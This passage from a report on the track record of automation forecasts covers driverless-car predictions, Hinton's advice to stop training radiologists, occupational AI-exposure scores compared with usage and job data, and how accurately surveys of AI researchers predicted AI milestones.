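Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has graded his own dated predictions every year since publishing them in January 2018, is harsher on the executives. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he checked twenty of their forecasts, and by his count none of the eighteen that had come due had come true. His count depends on a strict definition of "driverless" that excludes cars that sometimes need advice from a remote worker.

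Brooks also predicted that no taxi service in a major American city would carry passengers between points of their choice without a driver before 2032. Brooks concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like this, eight years early, but does not count it under the same definition. If the question is when people would ride in cars with nobody at the wheel, the executives' forecasts were several years too early and Brooks's was about eight years too late. Brooks also phrased most of the driving forecasts as "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast cannot prove too optimistic, because it stays correct even if the event never happens.

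### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

Waymo's public service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October the company ended restricted access in three of them, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its cars drive 50 million miles a quarter. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in every 16,000.

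California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 1.5 million rides there in September, or 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September, Waymo's cars drove 48% of their miles without a passenger.

The cars had 201 collisions in that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The regulator counts even the slightest contact, so the figure is not comparable with police records of human crashes. In a fairer comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

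### What held the cars back

Most driving is repetitive, and Google's software could do much of it by 2010. Rare situations are the best-supported explanation for the long wait afterwards. For example, on 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 of them, according to a company statement that Brooks quotes, but the software sometimes needed a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests for confirmation arrived at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

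Brooks saw a smaller example himself when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a delivery truck on a steep street. A nine-foot load was sticking out beyond the truck, and Brooks walked toward the car three times to keep it away. A human driver would have understood what was happening and turned around.

Waymo's cars seem to depend on people much less than Brooks supposed. Nobody outside the companies knew how often self-driving cars needed help, and he repeated a common belief that it was every few miles. Hubbard reports Californian data showing 161,824 stops with remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles, though the count may leave out help that cars receive while moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo's need for helpers is still growing in step with its driving.

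Serious accidents, a danger Frey and Osborne pointed to in 2023, also set the companies back. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. GM suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Brooks recounts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and did not resume for more than two months.

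The evidence that regulation caused the delay is weaker. Musk's 2015 forecast allowed one to three years for official approval, but the car was not ready. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), authorities did order robotaxis off the streets for causing traffic jams, getting in the way of emergency crews and injuring bystanders. They were reacting to bad driving, though, and in August 2026 California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties.

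Cost has also slowed the spread of driverless vehicles. Epoch AI distinguishes tasks that take heavy upfront and continuing investment to automate from tasks that cost almost nothing to automate. Frey and Osborne expected in 2013 that legal writing and truck driving would both soon be automated. A program that drafts contracts can reach every law office over the internet, but each driverless vehicle needs its own sensors, maintenance and parking. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs that a driver would have done, such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

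### Hinton's advice on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, which have now passed.

American hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists by then, 55% more than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Christensen and colleagues (2025), at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating patients on Medicare,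 the public insurance scheme for older Americans, in 2023. They projected that there would be about 47,100 by 2055, even if training places stayed the same.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that the original statement had been too broad, that it was meant to cover only image analysis, and that it had been wrong about timing but not direction. Hinton now expected radiologists and AI to read most scans together. This is a bigger retreat than it sounds, because the advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job and hospitals would not want many more scans.

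The best evidence on ability comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported mammogram reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most of the lower-risk images went to a single radiologist. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' readings by 44%.

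These percentages are shares of all the cancers found either at screening or before the next appointment. Cancers found between appointments were only 12% less common with AI, which could be chance, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the patient. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether AI alone would have done better than either group. It does show that a hospital can get at least as good a result with much less of a radiologist's time.

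### Why better software did not empty the reading rooms

Radiologists' other duties explain much of this. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, supervise the scanning, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Software that read every image perfectly would still leave radiologists most of their work. Epoch AI notes that when automation makes one task more productive, the tasks that still need people become more important. Cheaper reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, and an ageing population needs more of them anyway.

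Liability matters more in radiology than for taxis. A company that runs driverless cars can accept responsibility for their crashes, but a hospital that lets software read scans alone has to find an insurer. Mousa found malpractice policies that cover a reading only if a licensed doctor has reviewed it. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, nearly all of them as aids to a doctor. A hospital therefore pays for both the software and the radiologist, and saves money only if the radiologist works faster.

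Unfamiliar cases are a problem too, although the evidence is older. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a program to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, it did significantly worse on images from new hospitals than on images from the hospitals where it was trained. The program could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, so it may have been using differences between hospitals, such as how many of their patients had pneumonia, as a shortcut. Newer models have been trained on far more images, and the Swedish result shows that software can work well in a large screening programme. But mammography is an unusually uniform task, with the same few views of the same organ and one main question.

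A radiologist in the United States trains for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking new radiology trainees in 2017, the country would now be missing five graduating classes of about a thousand doctors each.

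## Do newer measures of job exposure predict better?

Frey and Osborne rated each occupation as a whole in their 2013 ranking, so they could not account for a job like radiology, where software does one part well but people still do the rest. Later researchers have mostly rated the parts of an occupation separately and combined the ratings into an exposure score. Three of the best-known scores are based on quite different evidence about what AI can do.

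### Abilities, patents and tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, updated a score they had published in full in 2021. They began with ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, and the 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe jobs, such as inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. They used crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability, and added up an ability's ten ratings to get its exposure, A. An occupation's score is the weighted average across its abilities:

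Exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is. Suppose a job needs only two abilities, with exposures of 6 and 2, and the first has three times the weight of the second. The job's exposure is (3 × 6 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 5. For the 2023 update, Felten and colleagues kept the ratings for language modelling and set those for the other nine applications to zero.

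In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) instead counted a task as exposed if its description overlapped with the text of AI patents. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Webb extracted 8,000 pairs of verbs and objects from 16,400 patents. If many patents mention diagnosing diseases, for example, a doctor's task that involves diagnosing diseases gets a high score. Webb also tried the method on older patents for software and industrial robots, and found that the occupations it rated as highly exposed had later lost jobs and pay. However, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* that patents mostly cover technology built into machines, whereas ChatGPT is a program.

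The most widely used score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a team mostly from OpenAI. They considered a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes a worker of average skill, with no loss of quality. Their raters gave each task one of these labels:

- E0: a language model would not halve the time.
- E1: a chatbot such as ChatGPT would halve it on its own.
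- E2: it would take extra software built on the model, or the ability to handle images.

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical teacher with five tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones.

| Task | Weight | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate an experiment in class | 2 | E0 | Pupils need a person in the room |
| Write questions about a set text | 2 | E1 | A chatbot can draft them |
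| Grade a class's essays | 2 | E2 | The teacher needs grading software |
| Supervise lunch | 1 | E0 | Pupils need a person in the room |
| Translate a letter to parents | 1 | E1 | A chatbot can translate it |

The E1 tasks have 3 of the 8 units of weight, so the teacher's exposure to a chatbot alone is 37.5%. Counting E2 tasks in full raises it to 62.5%. Eloundou and colleagues' preferred measure gives E2 tasks half credit, which puts the teacher at 50%.

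On that measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% depends heavily on the half credit for E2 tasks. By the human raters' labels, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% did if E2 tasks counted in full. The raters knew language models well but did not work in most of the occupations they judged, a weakness shared with the 2013 workshop. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and its ratings matched the human ones for about two-thirds of them.

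Estimates of total exposure still differ when newer models rate the tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate 18,796 tasks by updated rules, then adjusted the results using data on what people use AI for. They counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 score did when both gave E2 tasks half credit, but more when only E1 tasks counted. They argue that no data can determine how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe another test in which three newer models applied the original rules, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

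### Office work moves to the top

The newer ranking of occupations is very different from the 2013 one. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters judged that, with the right software, a language model could halve the time needed for every task done by mathematicians or by writers and authors. Frey and Osborne had ranked both among the occupations least likely to be automated. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks for dishwashers, whom the 2013 workshop had labelled fully automatable. The two rankings agree on some clerical work, and tax preparers are near the top of both.

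The score from Eloundou and colleagues better matches what machines have since learned to do, but they had already used GPT-4, so their score was closer to a description of what AI could already do than a forecast. Felten and colleagues deserve more credit for foresight because their 2021 score put desk work ahead of manual work before ChatGPT existed. Its twenty most exposed occupations included actuaries, accountants, judges and mathematicians, and none was manual. Programmers were not in the top twenty, though, and programming became one of the main uses of language models.

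### Do people use AI for the exposed tasks?

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches anonymised conversations with its language model, Claude, to O\*NET's list of tasks. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared four releases of the index with Eloundou and colleagues' labels. E1 tasks accounted for 68% of Claude use, although they make up only about one in seven tasks on the list. E0 tasks, about half the list, accounted for 3% of use.

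The scores do less well at ranking whole occupations. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared seven measures with Claude use across 586 occupations:

| Measure | Rank correlation with Claude use | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | 0.59 | 13% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, human ratings | 0.60 | 7% |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 score | 0.56 | 5% |
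| Range across all seven measures | 0.49 to 0.64 | 5 to 13% |

A rank correlation of 0.6 usually corresponds to a pairwise agreement of about 70%. The share of variation explained is much lower because it depends on amounts as well as order, and Claude use is extremely uneven. Programmers and software developers accounted for more than 13% of use. Proofreaders, payroll clerks and legal secretaries used Claude far less than expected from their exposure. Adhikari thinks this is because they often work inside rigid office systems that AI tools don't connect to, and under rules that restrict which software they can use.

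Data from one AI company can mislead because people may be using a competitor's product. Coverdale (2026), in *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure*, found a rank correlation of 0.43 between Felten's language score and Claude use in the United Kingdom. The comparison covered only 15 broad groups of occupations, so the correlation could be due to chance. Legal work ranked first on Felten's score but in the lower half for Claude use. British lawyers may be avoiding AI, or they may be using Microsoft Copilot, which Coverdale describes as the dominant choice in British legal services.

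Surveys avoid this problem by asking workers about any AI tool. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. When they compared broad occupational groups, AI use at work was about 5.5 points higher for every extra ten percentage points on Eloundou's score. Office and administrative staff again used AI less than their score implied, so the makeup of Claude's customer base doesn't fully explain their low use.

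Henseke and colleagues applied a version of Eloundou's rules to what British workers said about their own jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in the resulting index raised the predicted chance that a worker used AI by 12 percentage points. After they controlled for this index, Felten's and Webb's scores added nothing statistically significant. Asking workers what they do therefore seems to give a better forecast than assuming everyone with the same job title does the same work.

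### Do the scores measure AI or just desk work?

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) argues that Felten's and Eloundou's scores mostly measure how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, Felten's score had a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with an index of manual ability. For Eloundou's score, the correlations were 0.70 and −0.83. Felten's ten AI applications also contain much less information than they seem to, since a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation. When Felten and colleagues dropped nine of the ten applications in their own update, the new scores still had a correlation of 0.98 with the old ones.

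This is only a mild criticism of the scores as forecasts of where people will use AI, because language models do cognitive work and a measure of cognitive work should predict their use. But simply separating desk jobs from manual jobs would have given much the same forecast. Ranking desk jobs against each other is harder. Lawyers and programmers, for example, both do highly cognitive work but have used Claude at very different rates.

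The objection is more serious for research on jobs and pay, because desk jobs differ from manual jobs in many ways unrelated to AI. For example, if companies cut office staff after a rise in interest rates, high exposure scores will seem to have predicted the cuts. Rai found that exposed occupations pay more overall, but less than equally cognitive jobs with lower exposure.

The criticism mostly does not apply to Webb's score, whose correlation with cognitive ability is only 0.13. Webb's score is also almost uncorrelated with the other two, so it ranks occupations very differently. Rai did not test whether that ranking is right.

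### Adding records of use

Massenkoff and McCrory tried to improve on Eloundou's score by combining it with records of what people do with Claude. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if it gets at least half credit under Eloundou's score and the records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Tasks that people hand over fully to Claude get full weight, and tasks where Claude assists a person get half. An occupation's observed exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

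Observed exposure is much lower than the theoretical scores. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but observed exposure was 33%. Programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero exposure. Law and habit explain part of the gap. Authorising drug refills, for example, counts as fully exposed under Eloundou's score, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

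For every additional ten percentage points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected employment growth for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. Eloundou's score by itself had no such relationship with the projections.

Agreement between observed exposure and the government's projections is weak evidence that observed exposure predicts job losses, because the projections are also forecasts. The government's analysts and Anthropic's researchers could both be wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that past projections got the direction right but added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

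The relationship also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of American employment. When they adjusted the data to match the workforce, the relationship with the projections shrank by 45%. They also rebuilt the measure using different sets of conversations and compared each version with actual employment. More exposed occupations lost employment when the measure used consumer data, but the sign of the estimate reversed when it used data from businesses, which suggests that the measure partly reflects which Anthropic product supplied the data rather than a real property of the occupations.

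Observed exposure is not an independent check on Eloundou's score either. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task labelled E0 gets an observed exposure of zero, no matter how often people use Claude for it.

### Have exposed workers lost their jobs?

So far, most studies have found little or no effect on employment overall. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of American workers with the highest observed exposure to workers with none. Since the release of ChatGPT, unemployment had risen very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. They estimate they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point.

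Hartley and colleagues used Eloundou's score to predict how much each occupation would adopt AI, then examined job advertisements up to February 2025 and layoffs up to late 2025. An extra ten percentage points of predicted adoption was associated with 2.7% fewer advertisements. That difference could easily be chance, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 8%. They found no significant rise in layoffs. Workers expected much worse, on average putting their own chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%.

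The result changed when Hartley and colleagues used Anthropic's measure. Job advertisements then fell by 11% for every ten points of adoption, a statistically significant effect. They distrust this figure because companies already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, in which case the fall in hiring would be a cause of the high usage rather than a result of it. Their caution is reasonable, but the measure may also reflect real losses in the few occupations where people use AI heavily, which a score based on theory would miss.

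Some researchers have found larger effects. Henseke and colleagues estimate that British job advertisements in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% below the level implied by hiring patterns before ChatGPT. Dominski and Lee, as cited by Lund and colleagues, found that ten extra points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points by early 2025. But Massenkoff and McCrory found no noticeable rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. If AI had caused losses on that scale, unemployment there should have risen noticeably unless people quickly found other work or stopped looking.

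The evidence is stronger for young workers. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6 to 16%, mostly because companies hired fewer of them. In a government survey, Massenkoff and McCrory found that people of that age were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. This result was barely statistically significant, and they found no fall among older workers. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to college. Still, both data sources show a decline for the same age group, and employers can stop hiring beginners long before they lay anyone off.

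No single score has done well at predicting who becomes unemployed. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure measures and found that they correlated only weakly with each other, in some cases negatively. A combination of five measures, including Frey and Osborne's, explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. The scores are a fair guide to which kinds of work people use AI for, but there is little evidence that any one of them can predict which workers will lose their jobs.

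That could change, because most of the employment data come from a time when AI could speed up many tasks but finish few whole jobs. When the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, came out in 2025, the best AI agents completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Agents have become much more capable since then.

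## How accurate were the surveys of AI researchers?

Unlike exposure scores, which only rank occupations, surveys of AI researchers give dates, and many of those dates have now passed, so the forecasts can be checked. Katja Grace has surveyed researchers several times since 2016, mostly with the same questions, and Planned Obsolescence called the results the best systematic evidence of which milestones they expected AI to reach. The researchers did much better on timing than on order at first, but that did not last.

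### What the 2016 survey measured

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied. Each respondent judged only some of the 32 milestones, so some estimates may come from about two dozen people.

One group of researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other group estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within fixed periods, such as ten years. For writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, the first group's median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance (2018), 7 years for a 50% chance (2023) and 15 years for a 90% chance (2031).

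People in the first group favoured round numbers. Their median date for AI having an even chance of success was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones, including building any Lego set, writing simple Python programs and composing a Top 40 song. These medians don't show which of the 15 they expected first.

The results also depend on which group is used. The first group gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. When Grace and colleagues combined the two groups, only 20 had that chance, and the predicted date for the essay moved from 2023 to 2026.

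### Good timing by early 2023

Levermore graded only the first group, because none of the fixed periods had ended. Levermore compared the forecasts for five and a half years ahead with what AI had done after six and a half, to allow for the year that a laboratory might need to build a feasible system. Levermore estimated by eye the chance that the researchers would have given each milestone. These chances added up to about 9 expected milestones, and Levermore judged that AI had reached 10.

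The predicted pace was about right too. When Levermore made every predicted wait one and a half times as long, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to about 0.27, and when he shortened the waits by the same factor, it worsened to 0.29.

Alexander graded the milestones separately and differed from Levermore only in counting the history essay as met. He found the accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date, six came later or were overdue, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range that the researchers were fairly sure of. His favourite example was the essay, which AI managed in the predicted year, but that match depends on leaving out the second group.

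The milestones reached early were different kinds of task from those that were overdue. The six early ones included writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The overdue ones included StarCraft, Angry Birds and folding laundry. Planned Obsolescence described the same pattern, with language and programming ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics behind them. The forecasts were good on average because these errors cancelled out, but they still put the tasks in the wrong order.

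The Brier score of 0.21 is also no better than a forecaster could have achieved by knowing only how many milestones AI would reach, and not which ones. AI had reached 10 of the 32, or 31%, and giving every milestone a 31% chance would have scored 0.21 as well.

Levermore's method probably made the score worse, because it discarded detail by treating a milestone as having a 10% chance until the date given for a 50% chance had passed. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the other posted version of the grading, gives a score of 0.19 for the same forecasts.

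### Were the right milestones first?

To test whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first, Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. The Brier score worsened to 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that they did know. But Levermore used only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. By this report's calculation, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine scores as well as the real forecasts.

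Pairwise agreement directly tests whether the researchers predicted the right order. These figures are also this reference's own calculations from the published tables. AI had met ten milestones and not the other 22, which gives 220 pairs of one met and one unmet milestone. The researchers had given the earlier date to the met milestone in 105 pairs and to the unmet one in 57, and they had tied the two in 58. Counting each tie as half, pairwise agreement was 134 out of 220, or 61%. With so few milestones, random guessing would score at least this high about one time in seven.

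Many of the pairs that the researchers put in the wrong order consisted of a game and a language task. They expected AI to win at Angry Birds and StarCraft within four or five years and to write simple Python in ten. Recent news may have influenced them, since DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players two months before the survey opened.

### The same milestones in December 2026

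The ten-year dates from the 2016 survey have now arrived, and AI has already achieved two things that the researchers expected in the second half of the century. For twelve milestones, the table gives the median dates from the 2016 survey and its 2022 repeat, with a new verdict on each.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not met |
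| Beat the best players at StarCraft II from video of the screen | 2021 | 2025 | Probably not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Probably not met |
| Write a high-marked history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met by 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2027 | Probably met |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Probably met |
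| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Unclear |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 2026 | 2027 | Unclear |
| Build any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Probably not met |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Met, 2025 to 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Met in 2026, by most readings |

The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI had only a 10% chance of reaching the Putnam milestone by 2031. The Putnam is an annual mathematics exam for North American university students. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how an official proctor passed on the problems in December 2025 as each part of the exam began. The company's program, AxiomProver, solved all 12 on its own, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver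 at Putnam 2025*, it solved eight during the exam and the other four in the following days. Students get no extra days, so a strict grader might not accept the result. But AI has since moved on to problems much harder than exam questions, so the milestone has surely been within reach in 2026.

AI reached research mathematics within months. In June, Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second First Proof test. Peer-reviewed journals had already accepted some of AxiomProver's work, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

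On 6 October OpenAI published AI-written results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counted 722 papers in the release.

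Mathematicians' reactions suggest that the best of this work is easily good enough to publish. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed like "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques used in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

AI can arguably now do what the milestone was meant to describe, because the model produced results on open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. A strict grader could still object that the milestone's wording requires a model to think up its own theorems, whereas people supplied this one with about 4,000 problems. It produced results on fewer than one in ten of them.

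AI can now write both the essay and the Python programs that Grace and colleagues asked researchers about in 2016. The programming task was to write code that sorts a list. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in a 2026 AtCoder final and beat every human finalist.

Songs are harder to judge because a song's place in the charts depends on promotion and the singer's fame as well as the music, so a song could be good enough to chart and never do so. To show that AI can imitate a particular artist, someone would have to test whether experienced listeners could tell its songs from the artist's.

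Whether AI has met the survey's StarCraft milestone also depends on how strictly the wording is read. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it received the positions of units as data, while the survey described a program that watches the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other work. Someone might well be able to build the program described, but there is little reason to try.

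Robots have folded clothes in many demonstrations, but to meet the milestone they must be as fast as a typical clothing shop employee. There is indirect evidence that they are still too slow. ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* describes a ten-hour contest in May 2026 between one person and a team of robots working in shifts. They only had to find the barcode on each parcel and place it face down on a conveyor belt. The person won, despite taking breaks and stopping for lunch. Shirts are harder to handle than parcels, and a large Lego set has thousands of small pieces that must go in exactly the right place.

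With these results included, the 2016 order is about as accurate as guessing, which would give 50% pairwise agreement. Agreement falls from 61% to 50% if the essay, the Putnam and the theorems count as met and every other verdict stays as it was in 2023. It is 47% if translation, reading aloud and both songs also count as met, and 49% if laundry and Lego do too.

Mathematics accounts for most of the fall in agreement. The researchers placed the two mathematics milestones after everything else on the list, so each now counts as an error when paired with any task that AI has yet to do. Without those two milestones, agreement was 57% in 2023 and is between 53% and 59% now, depending on the doubtful cases. The researchers correctly predicted that, in mathematics, AI would match the best students before it did publishable research.

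The researchers' dates have been more accurate for the tasks that sound easier. Of the 28 milestones with a median date of 2026 or earlier, AI has met at least 11, or 15 if translation, reading aloud and the songs count. Some of the other verdicts from 2023 may also be out of date. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI would have met somewhat more than 14, because several of the dates passed years ago. The researchers were therefore roughly right or slightly too optimistic about these tasks, but their dates for the mathematics were 25 and 40 years too late.

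### Why the 2022 survey did worse

Grace ran the survey again in the summer of 2022. Alexander reports that the questions had the same wording and that only 45 of about 740 respondents had taken part in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed.

By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already reached some of them before the 2022 survey. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They expected AI to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python in 2025, but Alexander dates both to 2021.

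Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and so given a later date. Alexander tested this idea with five milestones that his judges thought ChatGPT was the first to meet. AI had not yet met these when the survey ran, so the assumption was correct for them. The right answer was a few months, but the median answers were between four and ten years.

His judges may have been generous to ChatGPT. One of these milestones, as Grace and colleagues worded it, requires AI to look up "any" easily searchable fact on the internet and give a better answer than an expert who can also search. ChatGPT could not search the internet when it came out, and it often made facts up. Another milestone requires AI to clearly explain a machine's moves in any game that machines play well. A stricter judge would date both achievements later, which would make the 2022 respondents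 less wrong. But they would still be wrong about poker and Python, and those errors show that many of them did not know what AI could already do outside their own specialities.

The researchers also predicted the order poorly. Alexander found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the dates respondents gave and what AI went on to achieve. The order in the 2016 survey was hardly better, although he presents the weak correlation as part of the decline since then. Correlating each milestone's predicted date with whether AI had met it by early 2023 gives 0.18 for the 2022 survey and 0.24 for the 2016 one. Pairwise agreement for 2022 is about 59%, leaving out the tasks that AI could already do, compared with 61% for 2016. The more accurate timing in 2016 had hidden how little the researchers knew about the order.

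The forecasts for mathematics had improved, however. The 2022 respondents expected AI to master the Putnam competition by 2027, 24 years sooner than earlier respondents had, and to prove publishable theorems by 2037, 29 years sooner. The Putnam forecast was only a year or two too late.

### Platt's law

Alexander's explanation for the decline starts from Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to put human-level AI about thirty years away. That is near enough to sound hopeful, but too far off for anyone to ask which line of research will get there. Alexander suggests that people answer questions about single tasks in much the same way, choosing a wait that suits how hard the task sounds and giving the same wait whatever year they are asked.

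Suppose a researcher answers "six years" whenever a task sounds moderately hard. That researcher would predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, even though the researcher used the same rule for both.

Alexander tested this by comparing the dates predicted in the two surveys, which were six years apart. If the researchers had been predicting an event with a fixed date and had learned nothing new, the dates would have stayed the same. If they had simply given the same number of years until each milestone, the dates would have been six years later in the second survey. The median milestone's date was three years later, halfway between the two.

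That figure probably overstates the habit, because some dates had to move once they had passed. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to win at Angry Birds in 2020, for example, and nobody in 2022 could sensibly give that answer again. The 15 milestones dated to 2026 in the first survey are a fairer test, because that year was still in the future. Their median shift was only one year.

A preference for round numbers fits the respondents' answers better than a tendency to predict the same wait every time. In 2022 the median answer was exactly five years for 16 of the 32 milestones and exactly ten for another six. Many tasks that were "ten years away" in 2016 were "five years away" by 2022, roughly as they should have been. But "five years" was also the answer for winning at poker, which AI had done three years earlier, and for building any Lego set, which it probably still can't do. People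 who give the same number for such different tasks can't predict their order, even if their timing is good on average.

The predicted wait for human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. These forecasts don't follow a strict form of Platt's law either, since the wait would then have stayed the same.

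### The 2023 survey

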